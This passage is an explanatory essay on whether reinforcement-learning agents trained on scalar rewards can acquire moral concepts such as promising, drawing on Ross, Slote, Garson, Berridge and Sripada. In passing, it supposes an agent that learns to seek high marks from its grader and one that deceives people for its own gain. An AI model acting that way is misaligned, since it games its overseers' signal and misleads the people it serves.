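# Whether agents trained on scalar rewards can learn moral concepts that go beyond pleasure and self-interest

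## What it means to learn a moral concept from a reward signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, something scores the result with a single number called a scalar reward, and a training procedure changes the agent so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Engineers use this method to train chess programs, walking robots and language models that answer questions.

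Moral concepts such as promise, right, fairness and wrong do not look like something an agent could learn from a score. Someone who understands promises knows that a promise can bind even when keeping it brings no pleasure or advantage. Many engineers nonetheless proceed as if training on a scalar reward can give an agent such a concept. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes a growing line of work in machine ethics, the field that tries to build agents that behave acceptably. This work treats moral good and evil as further goals for a user to specify, which a designer can write into the reward so that the agent learns them through standard training. Knoks and Slavkovik find this idea sensible but very general, and add that the criteria for calling such an agent's behaviour moral are often unclear.

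### How reinforcement learning works

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do there. The agent's policy is the rule, often a neural network, by which it chooses actions. After each action the agent moves to a new state and a reward arrives. Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over time with later rewards usually counted for less:

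G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1.

Take a courier robot with a parcel for an office four moves away. Each of the first three moves uses up battery charge and earns −1. The fourth delivers the parcel and earns +10. With γ = 0.9 the return is

G = −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × (−1) + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58.

The robot could instead dump the parcel at the first door for an immediate reward of +2 and nothing afterwards. Delivery has the higher return, 4.58 compared with 2. With γ = 0.5, however, the return from delivery falls to −0.5 and dumping has the higher return, although only the weight on later rewards has changed.

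A value function gives the return that an agent can expect from each state if it follows a given policy. We can calculate the robot's values by working backwards. The value is 10 just before the last move, −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 one move earlier, then 6.2, and 4.58 at the start. When outcomes depend on chance, the value is an average weighted by their probabilities. If the office is locked one time in four, and the last move then earns 0, the value at the start drops to about 2.76.

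The robot starts without these figures. One simple method records the average return that has followed each state, and shifts the policy towards actions that lead to states with better averages. Other methods adjust the policy directly. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. The reward often comes only once, at the end, from a grader, which can be a program, a person, or a reward model (a network trained on human judgements).

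In the standard set-up the reward is also Markov, meaning that it depends only on the present state and action. It therefore cannot depend on a promise made earlier unless the state includes a record of that promise.

### Three roles of reward

The robot's +10 reward fixes what counts as success. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and writes a reward function to convey it to a learner, Bob. Alice can know what task she wants done and still write a reward that fails to express it. If she rewards a chess program for capturing pieces, for example, it may learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

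The +10 is also a training signal, a quantity that the learning procedure uses to alter the policy. A reward can serve as a training signal without setting the standard. Abel and colleagues point to rewards that serve as "bread crumbs", which help the agent learn faster and need not define the task.

An agent trained on reward does not necessarily want reward, in the way a dog wants the biscuit its trainer holds. The robot's policy may take in camera images and battery level and output movements, with no input that carries the reward, because the training program does the arithmetic described above. Once training ends, there may be no further reward, and the robot still delivers parcels. An agent might come to want reward, particularly if it can form beliefs about how its grader works, but this would have to be discovered by studying the agent. It does not follow from the definition of reinforcement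 learning. Philosophers have long argued over a similar claim about humans, psychological hedonism, which holds that people ultimately want only pleasure.

Ordinary usage in the field blurs these roles. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that textbooks often present the user's goal as the agent's own and the agent as maximising its own reward. They take such talk at face value only for the sake of illustration. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, goes further and argues that a reinforcement learner is akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian, someone who judges each act by the pleasure and pain it produces. Roff reasons that both assess a present act by the future good it leads to, both need some non-moral signal to stand for that good (pleasure for the classical utilitarian, reward for the learner), and both maximise.

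Maximising reward resembles maximising pleasure in structure, but this does not make a reward-trained agent hedonistic. If a robot gets +1 for each can it picks up, its total reward is a count of cans. Roff grants that the design of the reward function determines which values the agent's behaviour realises, which considerably weakens the "hedonistic" label. If a designer subtracts 1 for every broken promise, training pushes the agent towards breaking fewer promises, whether or not anyone enjoys the result. Maximising one's own reward is also different from utilitarianism, which counts everybody's good. Whether a reward tracks someone's pleasure depends on how the designer built it.

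### Pleasure, prudence and duty

Whether a hedonic concept such as "enjoyable" or "contented" applies depends only on how pleasant or painful things are for someone. Prudential concepts concern a person's own well-being, interests and flourishing, which can diverge from pleasure. Smoking a cigarette, in an example from Knoks and Slavkovik, gives immediate pleasure but harms the smoker's health, while a run is uncomfortable but does the runner good.

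A non-hedonic normative concept is a concept of what is right, owed, fair or permitted that can apply differently to two situations even when pleasure and self-interest are equal in both. Such a concept can still depend partly on pleasure and pain. For example, cruelty is wrong largely because it causes pain.

Normative concepts also divide into evaluative ones (good, bad, better) and deontic ones (required, permitted, forbidden). Berker (2022), in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, treats these as separate families, each with its own logic. Goodness comes in degrees, and something can be neither good nor bad, but an act is either permitted or forbidden. Berker (2024), in *Is There Anti-Fittingness?*, describes the difference in terms of opposites. A forbidden act is simply one that is not permitted, but something can lack goodness without being bad, as a dull afternoon may.

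A scalar reward has degrees, a zero point and a negative side, so it looks evaluative. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that deontic terms such as "right" do not fit the reward itself but do fit actions indirectly, since an action is "right" relative to a given reward if the best policy includes it. They see a second mismatch, because an act such as smoking can be good in one respect and bad in another, while a single number can represent only one respect.

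Neither mismatch shows that reward cannot teach a deontic concept. A teacher may mark geometry homework out of ten, and the pupil may learn from the marks what a valid proof is, even though a proof is either valid or not. What a learner acquires can differ in form from the signal that taught it, so we have to examine the learner to find out what it learned.

### A promise nobody will check

Suppose a man, alone with his dying friend, promises to burn the friend's old notebook. After the friend dies, burning it would be a small nuisance, and nothing in it could help or embarrass anyone. If the man leaves it on a shelf, he harms no one and no one will ever know.

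The case is a simplified form of one that Ross (1939), in *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, put to utilitarian critics. In Ross's version a dying man, A, hands over property because B has promised to pass it on to C. C knows nothing of the arrangement, and B believes that the dead know nothing of the living. The goods that usually explain why people should keep promises are therefore missing. A cannot be gratified or disappointed, C has no hopes to dash, and a private breach will not weaken public trust. Ross argues that a utilitarian would have to tell B to put the property to its best use, whoever got it. He thought that honest people would see this as "an outrageous breach of trust". In the notebook case, there is also no loss to C.

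One learner might have the concept of a promise, while another has only the concept of a contented promisee (the person who receives the promise). In everyday life they agree. Liberman (2020), in an essay on marginal cases of promising, lists features that go together in a typical promise: the promisee wants the thing and expects it, the promisor intends to be bound, and a breach would do harm. Training on typical promises therefore cannot distinguish the two learners, however many examples it includes. The notebook case does distinguish them, because there is no longer a promisee to content.

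One awkward case is not enough, though. Skelton's encyclopedia entry *ROSS, William David (1877-1971)* discusses a similar example, published by Oliver Johnson in 1959, in which a man promises a dying friend to have him cremated instead of buried. Johnson meant it as an objection to Ross, who had held that keeping a promise is right only if it produces some good. One reply Skelton suggests for Ross is that keeping the promise satisfies the dead friend's interest and so benefits him. If that is correct, a learner with only the concept of a satisfied wish would burn the notebook too.

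Further cases can rule that learner out. In one from Ross, a foreigner misunderstands an idiom and believes, through no fault of the speaker, that he has received a promise. He would be as disappointed as if the promise had been real, yet the speaker has only a reason of kindness, not a promissory duty. Another case is release from a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes promissory duties as voluntary and owed only to the promisee, and reports David Owens's view that a promise gives the promisee authority over what the promisor does. The promisee can give up that authority while still hoping for the favour.

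| Case | Concept of a promise | Concept of a contented promisee | Concept of a satisfied wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend is waiting for a promised lift | Drive | Drive | Drive |
| The notebook, after a promise | Burn it | No reason to burn it | Burn it |
| The notebook, same wish but no promise | No promissory duty | No reason to burn it | Burn it |
| The foreigner's mistaken belief | No promissory duty | Do what he expects | Do what he expects |
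| The promisee grants release but would enjoy the favour | No promissory duty | Do the favour | Do the favour |

Philosophers disagree about whether the man ought to burn the notebook. Liberman (2020), in *Consequentialism and Promises*, reviews the replies of act consequentialists, who judge each act by its results. Jan Narveson holds that most people would not bother to keep a promise once the promisee had clearly stopped caring. Alastair Norcross suggests that people confuse the judgement that keeping the promise is right with the judgement that a person of good character would find it hard to break. Liberman disagrees with them and offers a more mundane case. A passenger on a stranded aeroplane promises a stranger that she will post a one-star review of the airline, but nobody will check and the review will make no difference. Liberman thinks she has at least a weak obligation to write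 it, but concedes that reactions to such low-stakes cases may be unclear.

This dispute matters less here than one might expect, because Narveson understands what a promise is even though he denies that it has force of its own. An agent that left the notebook on the shelf might likewise have the concept and give it no weight, so a tester has to check both how the agent classifies the case and what it does. The murkiness of the example matters more, because a single verdict on a strange case is weak evidence about people or machines. A pattern across many concrete cases is much stronger evidence.

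An agent can have the concept of a promise and still break one when enough good is at stake. Ross, a leading defender of a distinct duty to keep promises, suggested thinking of a promised benefit as n times as binding as the same benefit without a promise, where n is always greater than 1. If n were 2, an agent should keep a promise worth 1,000 units of good to the promisee rather than do something else worth 1,001, but should break it for an act worth more than 2,000. A numerical calculation can therefore represent this duty if it includes the factor n, which the utilitarian calculation leaves out.

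### Three questions and their tests

"Can reward teach the concept of a promise?" contains three questions, and evidence on one of them is often poor evidence on the others.

Whether a reward can express a moral concept depends only on whether some reward function favours the behaviour the concept calls for. Abel and colleagues make this precise for a set of acceptable policies chosen by a designer. In their main definition, a reward function realises that set when every policy in it earns the highest value obtainable from the starting state and every other policy earns strictly less. A proof or a counterexample can settle whether such a reward function exists, without training an agent. For instance, a grader that scores only visible contentment gives the same score in the two notebook cases, with the promise and without it, so it cannot express the difference. There are also more general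 limits on what Markov rewards can express.

Representation concerns what training leaves inside the agent. An agent that only stores the best action for each state it has met could keep every promise in its training and have nothing to apply to a new one. The first test is whether the agent sorts unfamiliar cases correctly, including cases like those in the table, where simpler concepts lead to different answers. An agent could still pass this test by using a substitute concept that the tester did not think of. Researchers can also search a neural network for a pattern of internal activity that appears only when someone has made a promise. Finding one does not show that the agent uses it, because networks can carry information that they never use. A stronger test is to suppress the pattern. If the agent then treats the promised notebook like the unpromised one, while its judgements about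 who is pleased or upset stay the same, the pattern functions as the agent's concept of a promise.

Motivation concerns what moves the agent to act. Knoks and Slavkovik contrast a donor who gives to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying with one who gives because it looks good. Both give the money, but only the first responds to the right feature of the situation. They similarly criticize an early simulated agent that did not know whether baking cakes or killing people was "ethical" and learned to ask a companion before acting. It asked because asking raised its expected reward, so any morality in its policy was incidental.

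To tell such motives apart, a tester has to make the norm conflict with the reward, for example by letting the agent learn that its grader now gives higher marks for breaking the promise and leaving the notebook on the shelf. If the agent still keeps its promise, that is some evidence that the norm motivates it, though a habit can also outlast the rewards that formed it. An agent that breaks the promise may still have the concept of a promise and give it some weight, just not enough to outweigh the reward on that occasion.

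A language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing about promises before it receives any reward, so it may already sort most of the cases in the table correctly. Reward training might then change only how often the model acts on a concept it learned from text. To attribute the concept itself to the reward, an experimenter would need to compare the model before and after reward training, or start with an agent that was never trained on text.

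## Whether a mind shaped by reward can want anything but reward

Parents teach children to share by praising them when they do and scolding them when they don't. *Psychological Egoism* (Feinberg, 1965) describes how egoists argue from this practice that if people behave well only once they see that they will benefit, self-interest was probably their motive all along. Psychological egoism is the view that all of a person's ultimate desires, those held for their own sake, concern that person's own benefit. Psychological hedonism is the version in which pleasure is the only benefit. If the argument works for children, it may also work for an agent trained on reward. Such an agent could know exactly what a promise is and still care only about the reward for keeping one.

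### Slote's argument from reinforcement

Slote (1964), in *An Empirical Basis for Psychological Egoism*, built a more careful version on the learning theories of behaviourists such as Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner, who explained behaviour by its history of reward and punishment. It has four steps:

1. People are born with a few primary drives, such as hunger, thirst, sleep and sex, and these drives are basically selfish.
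2. Every other motive, including generosity, grows out of the primary drives through reinforcement. A child who gets food and comfort from a pleased parent comes to want the parent's approval, and then to want to do whatever earns it.
3. These later motives have no "functional autonomy", which means that they do not outlast the primary rewards behind them.
4. Nobody keeps up a sacrifice unless it brings a greater primary reward in return.

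If all four steps are true, a lifelong volunteer keeps helping only because helping continues to benefit them. The fourth step is needed because, without it, a volunteer might need an occasional reward to keep helping and still give up far more than they got back, which would hardly be selfish.

Slote thinks the origin of a motive proves nothing by itself. A woman may start visiting an elderly neighbour for the cake and keep visiting after the neighbour can no longer bake. The argument therefore depends on the third step, which Slote tests by extinction. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food gradually stops pressing when the food stops coming. Similarly, an experimenter could cut off every primary reward that reinforces an altruistic desire and see whether the desire dies out. For the visitor, this would mean removing the cake, the thanks, the company and the good opinion of friends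 for long enough to rule out a habit that is slow to fade.

Slote claimed only that there was some reason to think the behaviourist theory might be true, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* notes that he seems to have rejected egoism in later work. Later evidence also counts against his premises. The encyclopedia cites a 2007 study by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, in which children as young as 14 months spontaneously helped someone who seemed to need it. These children had had little time to learn that helping benefits them. An egoist can reply that children are born believing it does, but then reinforcement would not be the source of the motive, as the second step requires.

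Even hunger does not fit the view, held by drive theorists of Slote's time, that reward is relief from an unpleasant drive. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein but kept eating their usual meals until they became obese. In another experiment, rats pressed a bar to send food straight to their stomachs only when they also got a sweet taste in the mouth. These findings are strong evidence against drive reduction but much weaker evidence against egoism, because a tasty meal still benefits the eater.

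### Desires that outgrow their origins

Joseph Butler, an English bishop, argued against hedonism in 1726 that pleasure comes from satisfying a desire we already have for something other than pleasure. Eating food gives more pleasure than swallowing a stone because we have an appetite for food. Similarly, coming second delights a runner who hoped for a top-three finish and disappoints one who cared only about winning.

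The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson reply in *Unto Others* (1998) that Butler has not shown that we want food for its own sake. A person might want food only as a way of getting pleasure, and then enjoy the meal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Butler's point works best against one particular argument for egoism, that because we get pleasure from an action, we must have done it for the pleasure. The point is still useful, because egoists sometimes suggest that a soldier who dies for his comrades is sparing himself years of guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that he may feel guilt only because he already wants to do what is right.

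John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), described how people might come to want for its own sake something they first wanted as a means. Some people want money at first for what it buys and later for itself, and a miser will go without comforts rather than spend it. Mill thought that people could likewise begin by behaving well to gain pleasure or avoid pain and later value good conduct for its own sake. But he also held that such people find it pleasant to know they are virtuous, or painful to know they are not, and that virtue has become part of their happiness. It is therefore hard to tell whether they have stopped pursuing pleasure or now get it from virtue itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* counts Mill as an egoist, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other readings as possible.

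The psychologist Gordon Allport made a broader claim in 1937, when he introduced the term "functional autonomy" for motives that outlast the needs they first served. One of his examples is a sailor who came to love the sea while earning a living on it, and who still longs for it years later as a rich banker. A behaviourist can answer that the sea has pleasures of its own, or that habits rewarded only now and then fade slowly. *The Truth in Psychological Egoism* (LaFollette, 1988) quotes the philosopher John Dewey's remark that almost any activity becomes pleasant once it is a habit, and painful to give up. The banker's longing no longer depends on a sailor's wage, but it may still depend on other rewards.

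Evolution is a clearer example of a process that selects for one thing and produces a desire for another. Thirst may exist only because it helped our ancestors reproduce, yet a thirsty person wants water and need not care about reproduction. William James compared this to a steamship, which burns coal throughout its voyage but does not sail in order to burn coal.

Sober and Wilson argue that evolution probably did give people unselfish ultimate desires. To get parents to look after children, evolution could give them an ultimate desire for the child's welfare, or it could give them only a desire for pleasure and make childcare pleasant. Both designs use beliefs and desires, so they were about equally available to evolution and needed about the same energy to run. But the hedonistic parent must also believe that helping the child will bring more pleasure than any alternative, and a parent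 who loses that belief stops helping. The altruistic design doesn't depend on that belief, so it has fewer ways to fail.

Stephen Stich objects that no evidence might be able to dislodge the belief, and the hedonist would then be just as dependable. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, thinks this reduces the difference in reliability but doesn't eliminate it, since a mutation could still prevent the belief from forming, and small differences add up over many generations. Garson considers the reliability argument strong but not decisive. Stich is surely right that evolution does not always find the better design. The argument also concerns desires that evolution would produce, whereas Slote was asking what sustains a learned desire.

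### Garson's two kinds of hedonism

Much of this dispute conflates two claims that Garson separates. One is inferential hedonism, a theory about the content of ultimate desires. On this view, they are all about one's own pleasure and pain, and a person wants anything else only because she believes that getting it will bring her pleasure or be part of her pleasure.

Reinforcement hedonism is the theory that ultimate desires last only because they are linked to pleasure. The desires themselves can be for anything. A mother can want her child to be well and want nothing further from it, but on this theory her desire lasts because of its link to pleasure, whatever she believes about that link. She may get pleasure when the desire is satisfied, or just from imagining that it is. Garson includes imagined satisfaction to account for desires that people never fulfil, such as a monk's lifelong desire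 for sex. It also covers a person who enjoys the thought of revenge while knowing that they wouldn't enjoy taking it.

The two views, and Allport's, make different predictions about a mother whose beliefs about pleasure come apart from the facts:

| What changes | Inferential hedonism | Reinforcement hedonism | Functional autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for her child still pleases her, but she becomes convinced that it won't | She stops wanting to | She still wants to | She still wants to |
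| Neither the care nor the thought of it pleases her any more, but she believes that it will | She still wants to | The desire fades | She still wants to |

Slote's extinction test resembles the second case because it involves removing the reward and seeing whether the desire lasts. If the desire fades, this shows that it depended on the reward, but not that she wanted the child to be well for the sake of the reward. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes motives that fail Slote's test as merely instrumental, but this does not follow on Garson's distinction. An instrumental desire depends on a belief about what it will lead to, and a desire can fade once it is no longer rewarded even if the person never held such a belief.

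LaFollette, whose essay prompted Garson's distinction, illustrates the point with the example of a woman who cooks a special meal for her husband. She will probably enjoy pleasing him. But if she is cooking for his sake, she would do it even when she knew it would bring her no direct satisfaction, and she would not give it up for an easier way to feel good. LaFollette still thinks that people eventually give up activities that never satisfy them, including moral ones.

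Garson cites experiments by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson as evidence. A rat drinks sugar water, and hours later the experimenter makes it feel sick. The rat still seeks out sugar water the next time, and loses interest only after it tastes the drink again and immediately feels sick. Dickinson concludes that pleasure and pain tie an animal's goals to its bodily needs by raising or lowering the value of those goals, and that pleasure is not usually the goal itself. Garson concedes, crediting the philosopher Chandra Sripada, that an inferential hedonist could also explain the rat's behavior, perhaps by saying that it has learned a new fact about what sugar water feels like. The experiment therefore supports reinforcement hedonism only if Sober and Wilson, or someone else, have already given a reason to reject inferential hedonism.

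The theory's weakest claim is that only pleasure sustains ultimate desires. Garson admits to having no argument that rules out other mechanisms and leaves the question to experiment. But even if the theory is false, it is useful to distinguish what sustains a desire from what the desire is for, because a desire can depend entirely on reward without being a desire for reward.

Some philosophers still see something selfish in a desire produced by reward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz (2019) classify ultimate desires for other people's welfare as "non-classically" altruistic if reward produced them. They speak of a taint of egoism but still count these desires as altruistic. A desire to do one's duty would refute egoism without establishing altruism, since it need not be about anyone's welfare. So even if pleasure sustains a man's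 desire to honour a promise to a dead friend, he may simply want to honour the promise.

### Reward and pleasure in the brain

Carolyn Morillo (1990) tried to defend hedonism with neuroscience. She argued, mainly from research with rats, that the brain's reward centre, which drives action, is also its pleasure centre. In her view, we ultimately want the internal reward event itself, because we find it satisfying. She called the idea highly speculative.

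Later experiments separated her two centres. Berridge distinguishes "wanting", an urge triggered by cues for a reward and dependent on the brain chemical dopamine, from "liking", the pleasure of the reward itself. In rats, "liking" comes from a few hotspots, each about a cubic millimetre. Stimulating these with opioids and related chemicals can double or triple the animal's pleasure reactions, while dopamine raises only "wanting". Similarly, in people, Berridge reports that at least 15% of Parkinson's patients on drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors develop compulsions such as gambling or shopping, apparently without enjoying them any more than before.

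These findings undermine Morillo's argument, but inferential hedonism can survive them, because a compulsive gambler may still expect to enjoy the next bet. Garson knew of no well-documented case of a person who strongly wanted something while believing that it would bring no pleasure. Schroeder (2014), in *Psychological Hedonism Refuted by Philosophy and Neuroscience, Working Together*, agrees that Berridge's arguments do not refute hedonism on their own, although he thinks that they can with some help from philosophy. The findings may be a bigger problem for reinforcement hedonism. If dopamine strengthens desires by one route while pleasure arises by another, pleasure does not sustain those desires, and Garson accepts that such a finding would undermine the theory. In any case, a craving to gamble is very different from a desire to do right.

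Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly have proposed defining desire by reward rather than pleasure. In their reward theory of desire (2014), wanting something for its own sake consists in the brain treating it as a reward, which is anything that triggers a certain kind of learning. As Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, the brain continually predicts how much reward is coming, compares this with what arrives, and uses the difference to revise the values it assigns to things. If keeping a promise can produce a positive signal of this kind in someone, and not merely because of what it leads to, that person wants promise-keeping for its own sake. Since wanting a thing consists in treating it as a reward, the question of whether we want things or only the reward they bring loses much of its force.

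Pober thinks that Arpaly and Schroeder's theory identifies desire with the wrong part of the reward mechanism. In one example, Marge is disgusted by the idea of frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. Since they rewarded her on the first bite, Arpaly and Schroeder seem to have to say that she had wanted them all along, or that she had always wanted something frog legs happen to provide. Pober instead identifies desire with the brain's expectation of reward, which Marge lacked until she had tasted them. The expectation also comes early enough to cause an action, while the reward comes after it. A review of Schroeder's earlier book, *Three Faces of Desire*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a different objection. Schroeder treats hunger as a means to keeping the body's chemistry in balance, and the reviewer doubts that this balance is all that a hungry child reaching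 for a bread roll wants for its own sake.

Pleasure can play a large part in desire even if it is not what we desire. Carruthers (2025), in *Pleasure and Desire*, argues that wanting something means representing it with some pleasure built into the representation. When we imagine doing something, the brain's valuation networks respond to the imagined outcome with pleasure or displeasure, and we decide partly on that basis. Carruthers (2023), in *Human Motives*, avoids hedonism by holding that pleasure presents its object as good, much as vision presents a tomato as red. Someone who feels pleasure at the thought of keeping her word sees keeping it as good. Carruthers thinks this leaves room for real altruism and for motives of duty.

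### A standard the agent did not choose

Even if a reward-based agent can want something other than pleasure, it may be unable to choose what it ultimately wants. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada imagines an agent whose reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. If the agent knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it will always choose cheese. Learning cannot change this, because the reward function defines what counts as learning well. Sripada concludes that an agent with a bad reward function is not truly responsible for the bad things it does, and that the same would be true of people if our minds work this way.

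One reply is to let the agent learn its reward function. Something must then score the candidate functions, and Sripada points out that this higher standard is also fixed in advance. Another reply compares aims to beliefs. People who start with different opinions can converge on the truth given enough evidence, so perhaps agents with different rewards could converge on the right aims. Sripada answers that starting opinions correspond to an agent's early estimates of what its actions are worth, which experience corrects, and not to its reward function. The reward function corresponds to the rule that scores opinions for accuracy, which evidence does not change.

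A designer could also give the agent the target "do whatever morality requires" and let it work out the details. The agent might at first deceive people for its own gain, then stop after reflecting that it could not want everyone to do so. Sripada objects that the designer could just as easily have chosen "do whatever your selfish interests require", in which case the same reflection would not have led the agent to stop.

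This is a serious worry about praise and blame, but it does not show that the agent is selfish. The agent with the moral target pursues what morality requires, even though somebody else chose the target. Sripada also allows that an agent can come to care about new things, although the basis on which it forms these attachments stays fixed. For example, a boy who enjoys displays of athletic skill and his father's company may become attached to the Detroit Lions, an American football team, whose victories then become rewarding in themselves.

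The argument also assumes that a competent agent is one that gets the most reward. Designers judge a learner this way, but the trained agent may not be trying to get reward. A robot that keeps delivering parcels after its designer starts rewarding something else is making a mistake by the designer's standard, but whether it is failing at its own goals depends on what goals it learned in training.

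### The extinction test for a trained network

Engineers can run Slote's test far more cleanly on the courier robot from the previous section than on a person. With γ = 0.9, delivering the parcel had a return of 4.58, compared with 2 for dumping it at the first door. Suppose the designer stops rewarding deliveries.

If the designer has also frozen the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to its inputs, the robot will keep delivering parcels without reward until it breaks down.

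If training continues, the result depends on the method. Suppose the robot keeps an estimate of the reward for the last move, and after each delivery shifts it a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. Deliveries now bring a reward of 0, so the estimate falls from 10 to 9, then 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and 5.90. The robot values the whole trip at −2.71 for the first three moves plus 0.729 times its estimate for the last. After four unrewarded deliveries, the trip still looks slightly better than dumping, at about 2.07. After the fifth, its estimated value drops to about 1.59, and the robot starts leaving parcels at the first door.

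Other methods adjust the policy directly, in proportion to each reward. If every reward becomes exactly 0, the simplest of these makes no adjustment and the habit remains. If the method first subtracts the average of recent rewards, an unrewarded delivery scores below average and the habit weakens, at least until the average also falls to 0. Rewarding the robot for doing something else would be a much stronger test than giving it no reward.

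The frozen robot passes Slote's test too easily, because it can no longer learn and so cannot lose anything it has learned. Allport's banker kept his love of the sea even though he could still learn. A frozen network that had learned to seek high marks from its grader would also keep seeking them, so the robot's persistence does not show that it values deliveries or promises for their own sake.

Even if a robot's desire fades under continued training, this does not show that the robot wanted reward. The training program alters the weights whether or not the robot has any beliefs about reward. If a drug slowly destroyed a mother's love for her child, we would not conclude that she had loved the child in order to avoid the drug. In Garson's terms, a network in training fits reinforcement hedonism, with reward in place of pleasure. Its dispositions can be about anything, but they may last only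 as long as they lead to reward.

Whether the frozen robot wants anything depends on what a desire is. If a desire is just a disposition to act, the robot wants to deliver parcels. Against this view, Pober recalls Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. The man does not seem to want the radios on, and the robot may be like him. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, a system with no reward learning has no desires. Oddly, this means that a robot would lose all its desires when its engineers switched off training, although it behaved exactly as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which a desire is a state whose function is to produce actions. On that view, the frozen robot would keep its desires, provided that training can give a state a function.

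The test from the previous section, in which an agent learns that its grader now favours breaking a promise, is a better guide to motive. If the experimenter freezes the weights, only the agent's beliefs about the reward change, as in the first row of the table above. An agent that still kept its promises would fit Alex Turner's argument that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal. A language model can take this test because it can read that its grader has changed, but the courier robot cannot because it has no beliefs about its reward.

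## How philosophers explain the acquisition of moral concepts

An agent must have the concept of a promise to keep one simply because it promised. Most children learn that concept within a few years, along with those of theft, fairness and cruelty, although hardly anyone defines the words for them. Philosophers disagree about what children start with and what they learn from, and therefore about whether scalar rewards could teach the same concepts.

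### Hitting and pyjamas

From the 1970s onwards, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues interviewed children about misbehaviour, such as hitting another child or coming to school in pyjamas. They asked whether each act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or at a school with no rule against it. Children as young as three or four tended to say that hitting would still be wrong, because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas would be fine. Turiel concluded that children distinguish moral rules, which concern harm, fairness and rights, from conventional rules, which depend on authority and local custom.

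If children simply learn which acts bring punishment, it is hard to explain how they learn that hitting is wrong even when a teacher permits it, while wearing pyjamas to school is wrong only when the teacher forbids it. Suppose a parent punishes both acts with a reward of −1. A child could not tell the two kinds of rule apart from those rewards. A penalty of −5 for hitting would mark it as worse, but would not show that it is wrong regardless of what the teacher permits. To teach that, the penalty for pyjamas would have to disappear whenever the teacher permitted them, while the penalty for hitting stayed. A designer could arrange this for a machine, but few children ever meet a teacher who permits hitting.

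Later work complicated this distinction. Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) asked people in Brazil and the United States about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Many people, especially poorer ones, thought such acts wrong even in a country where they were customary. Daniel Kelly and colleagues (2007) found the reverse pattern with a harmful act. Many adults who condemned a ship's officer for whipping a sailor today said it would have been acceptable three centuries ago, when whipping was normal practice. Defenders of Turiel can reply that these adults may have believed that whipping once kept ships safe. Even so, harm and independence from authority do not always go together. An account of moral learning has to explain why children treat some rules as binding whatever the teacher says, and why people disagree about which rules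 these are.

### Moral sense and sympathy

Francis Hutcheson, an Irish philosopher writing in 1725, thought that people are born with a moral sense, which makes them feel approval when they see kindness and disapproval when they see malice. He argued that self-interest could not produce these feelings. A fertile field may benefit us as much as a generous friend does, but we approve only of the friend. An offer of money may persuade us to cheat an orphan, but we still disapprove of the act.

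In Hutcheson's account, the learner already feels approval for kindness and needs only to notice people's motives. Rewarding an agent for benefits to itself could not replace that feeling, because a fruitful field and a generous friend would earn the same score if they benefited the agent equally. A designer could instead employ a grader who has a moral sense and approves of kind acts. The agent might then learn to recognise kindness, or only what this grader likes.

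David Hume, a Scottish philosopher of the next generation, tried to do without a special sense. He thought we approve of kindness because of sympathy, our tendency to share other people's feelings. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, describes Humean sympathy as simulating what it is like to be in another position, including our own future position. It leads us to approve of traits that benefit people generally, and it requires no inborn moral principles.

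But sympathy favours people close to us. Hume's remedy was to judge from a "general point of view", considering how a person's character affects the people around them rather than how it affects us. For example, a diligent servant may win more of our affection than Marcus Brutus, a Roman we know only from history books, but we do not conclude that the servant is more admirable. Hume thought we learn to make this correction because we could hardly talk to one another about character if everyone judged from their own position.

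The designers of some simulated agents imitate sympathy by including other people's pleasure and pain in the reward. Correcting this sympathy for partiality is harder, because an agent that receives more reward for helping its owner than for helping a stranger has no reason to think the difference is a bias. In Hume's account, people discover such biases by disagreeing with others who have different personal ties.

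Hume denied that sympathy alone could explain promises. He called fidelity to promises an artificial virtue because it depends on a practice that people set up to serve their own interests. Sympathy with everyone who benefits from the practice then leads people to approve of keeping promises, even when keeping a particular promise does no good. On this view, an agent can learn what a promise is only among others who make and rely on promises, so a courier robot working alone could not learn it from any reward.

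### Mikhail's moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail thinks that children start with much more. His *Universal moral grammar* (2007) models moral knowledge on Noam Chomsky's theory of language, which holds that children are born with a grammar that experience only has to adjust. His main examples are trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. Most people think a bystander may switch the trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person, but may not push a man off a footbridge to stop it, even though one person dies and five are saved in both cases.

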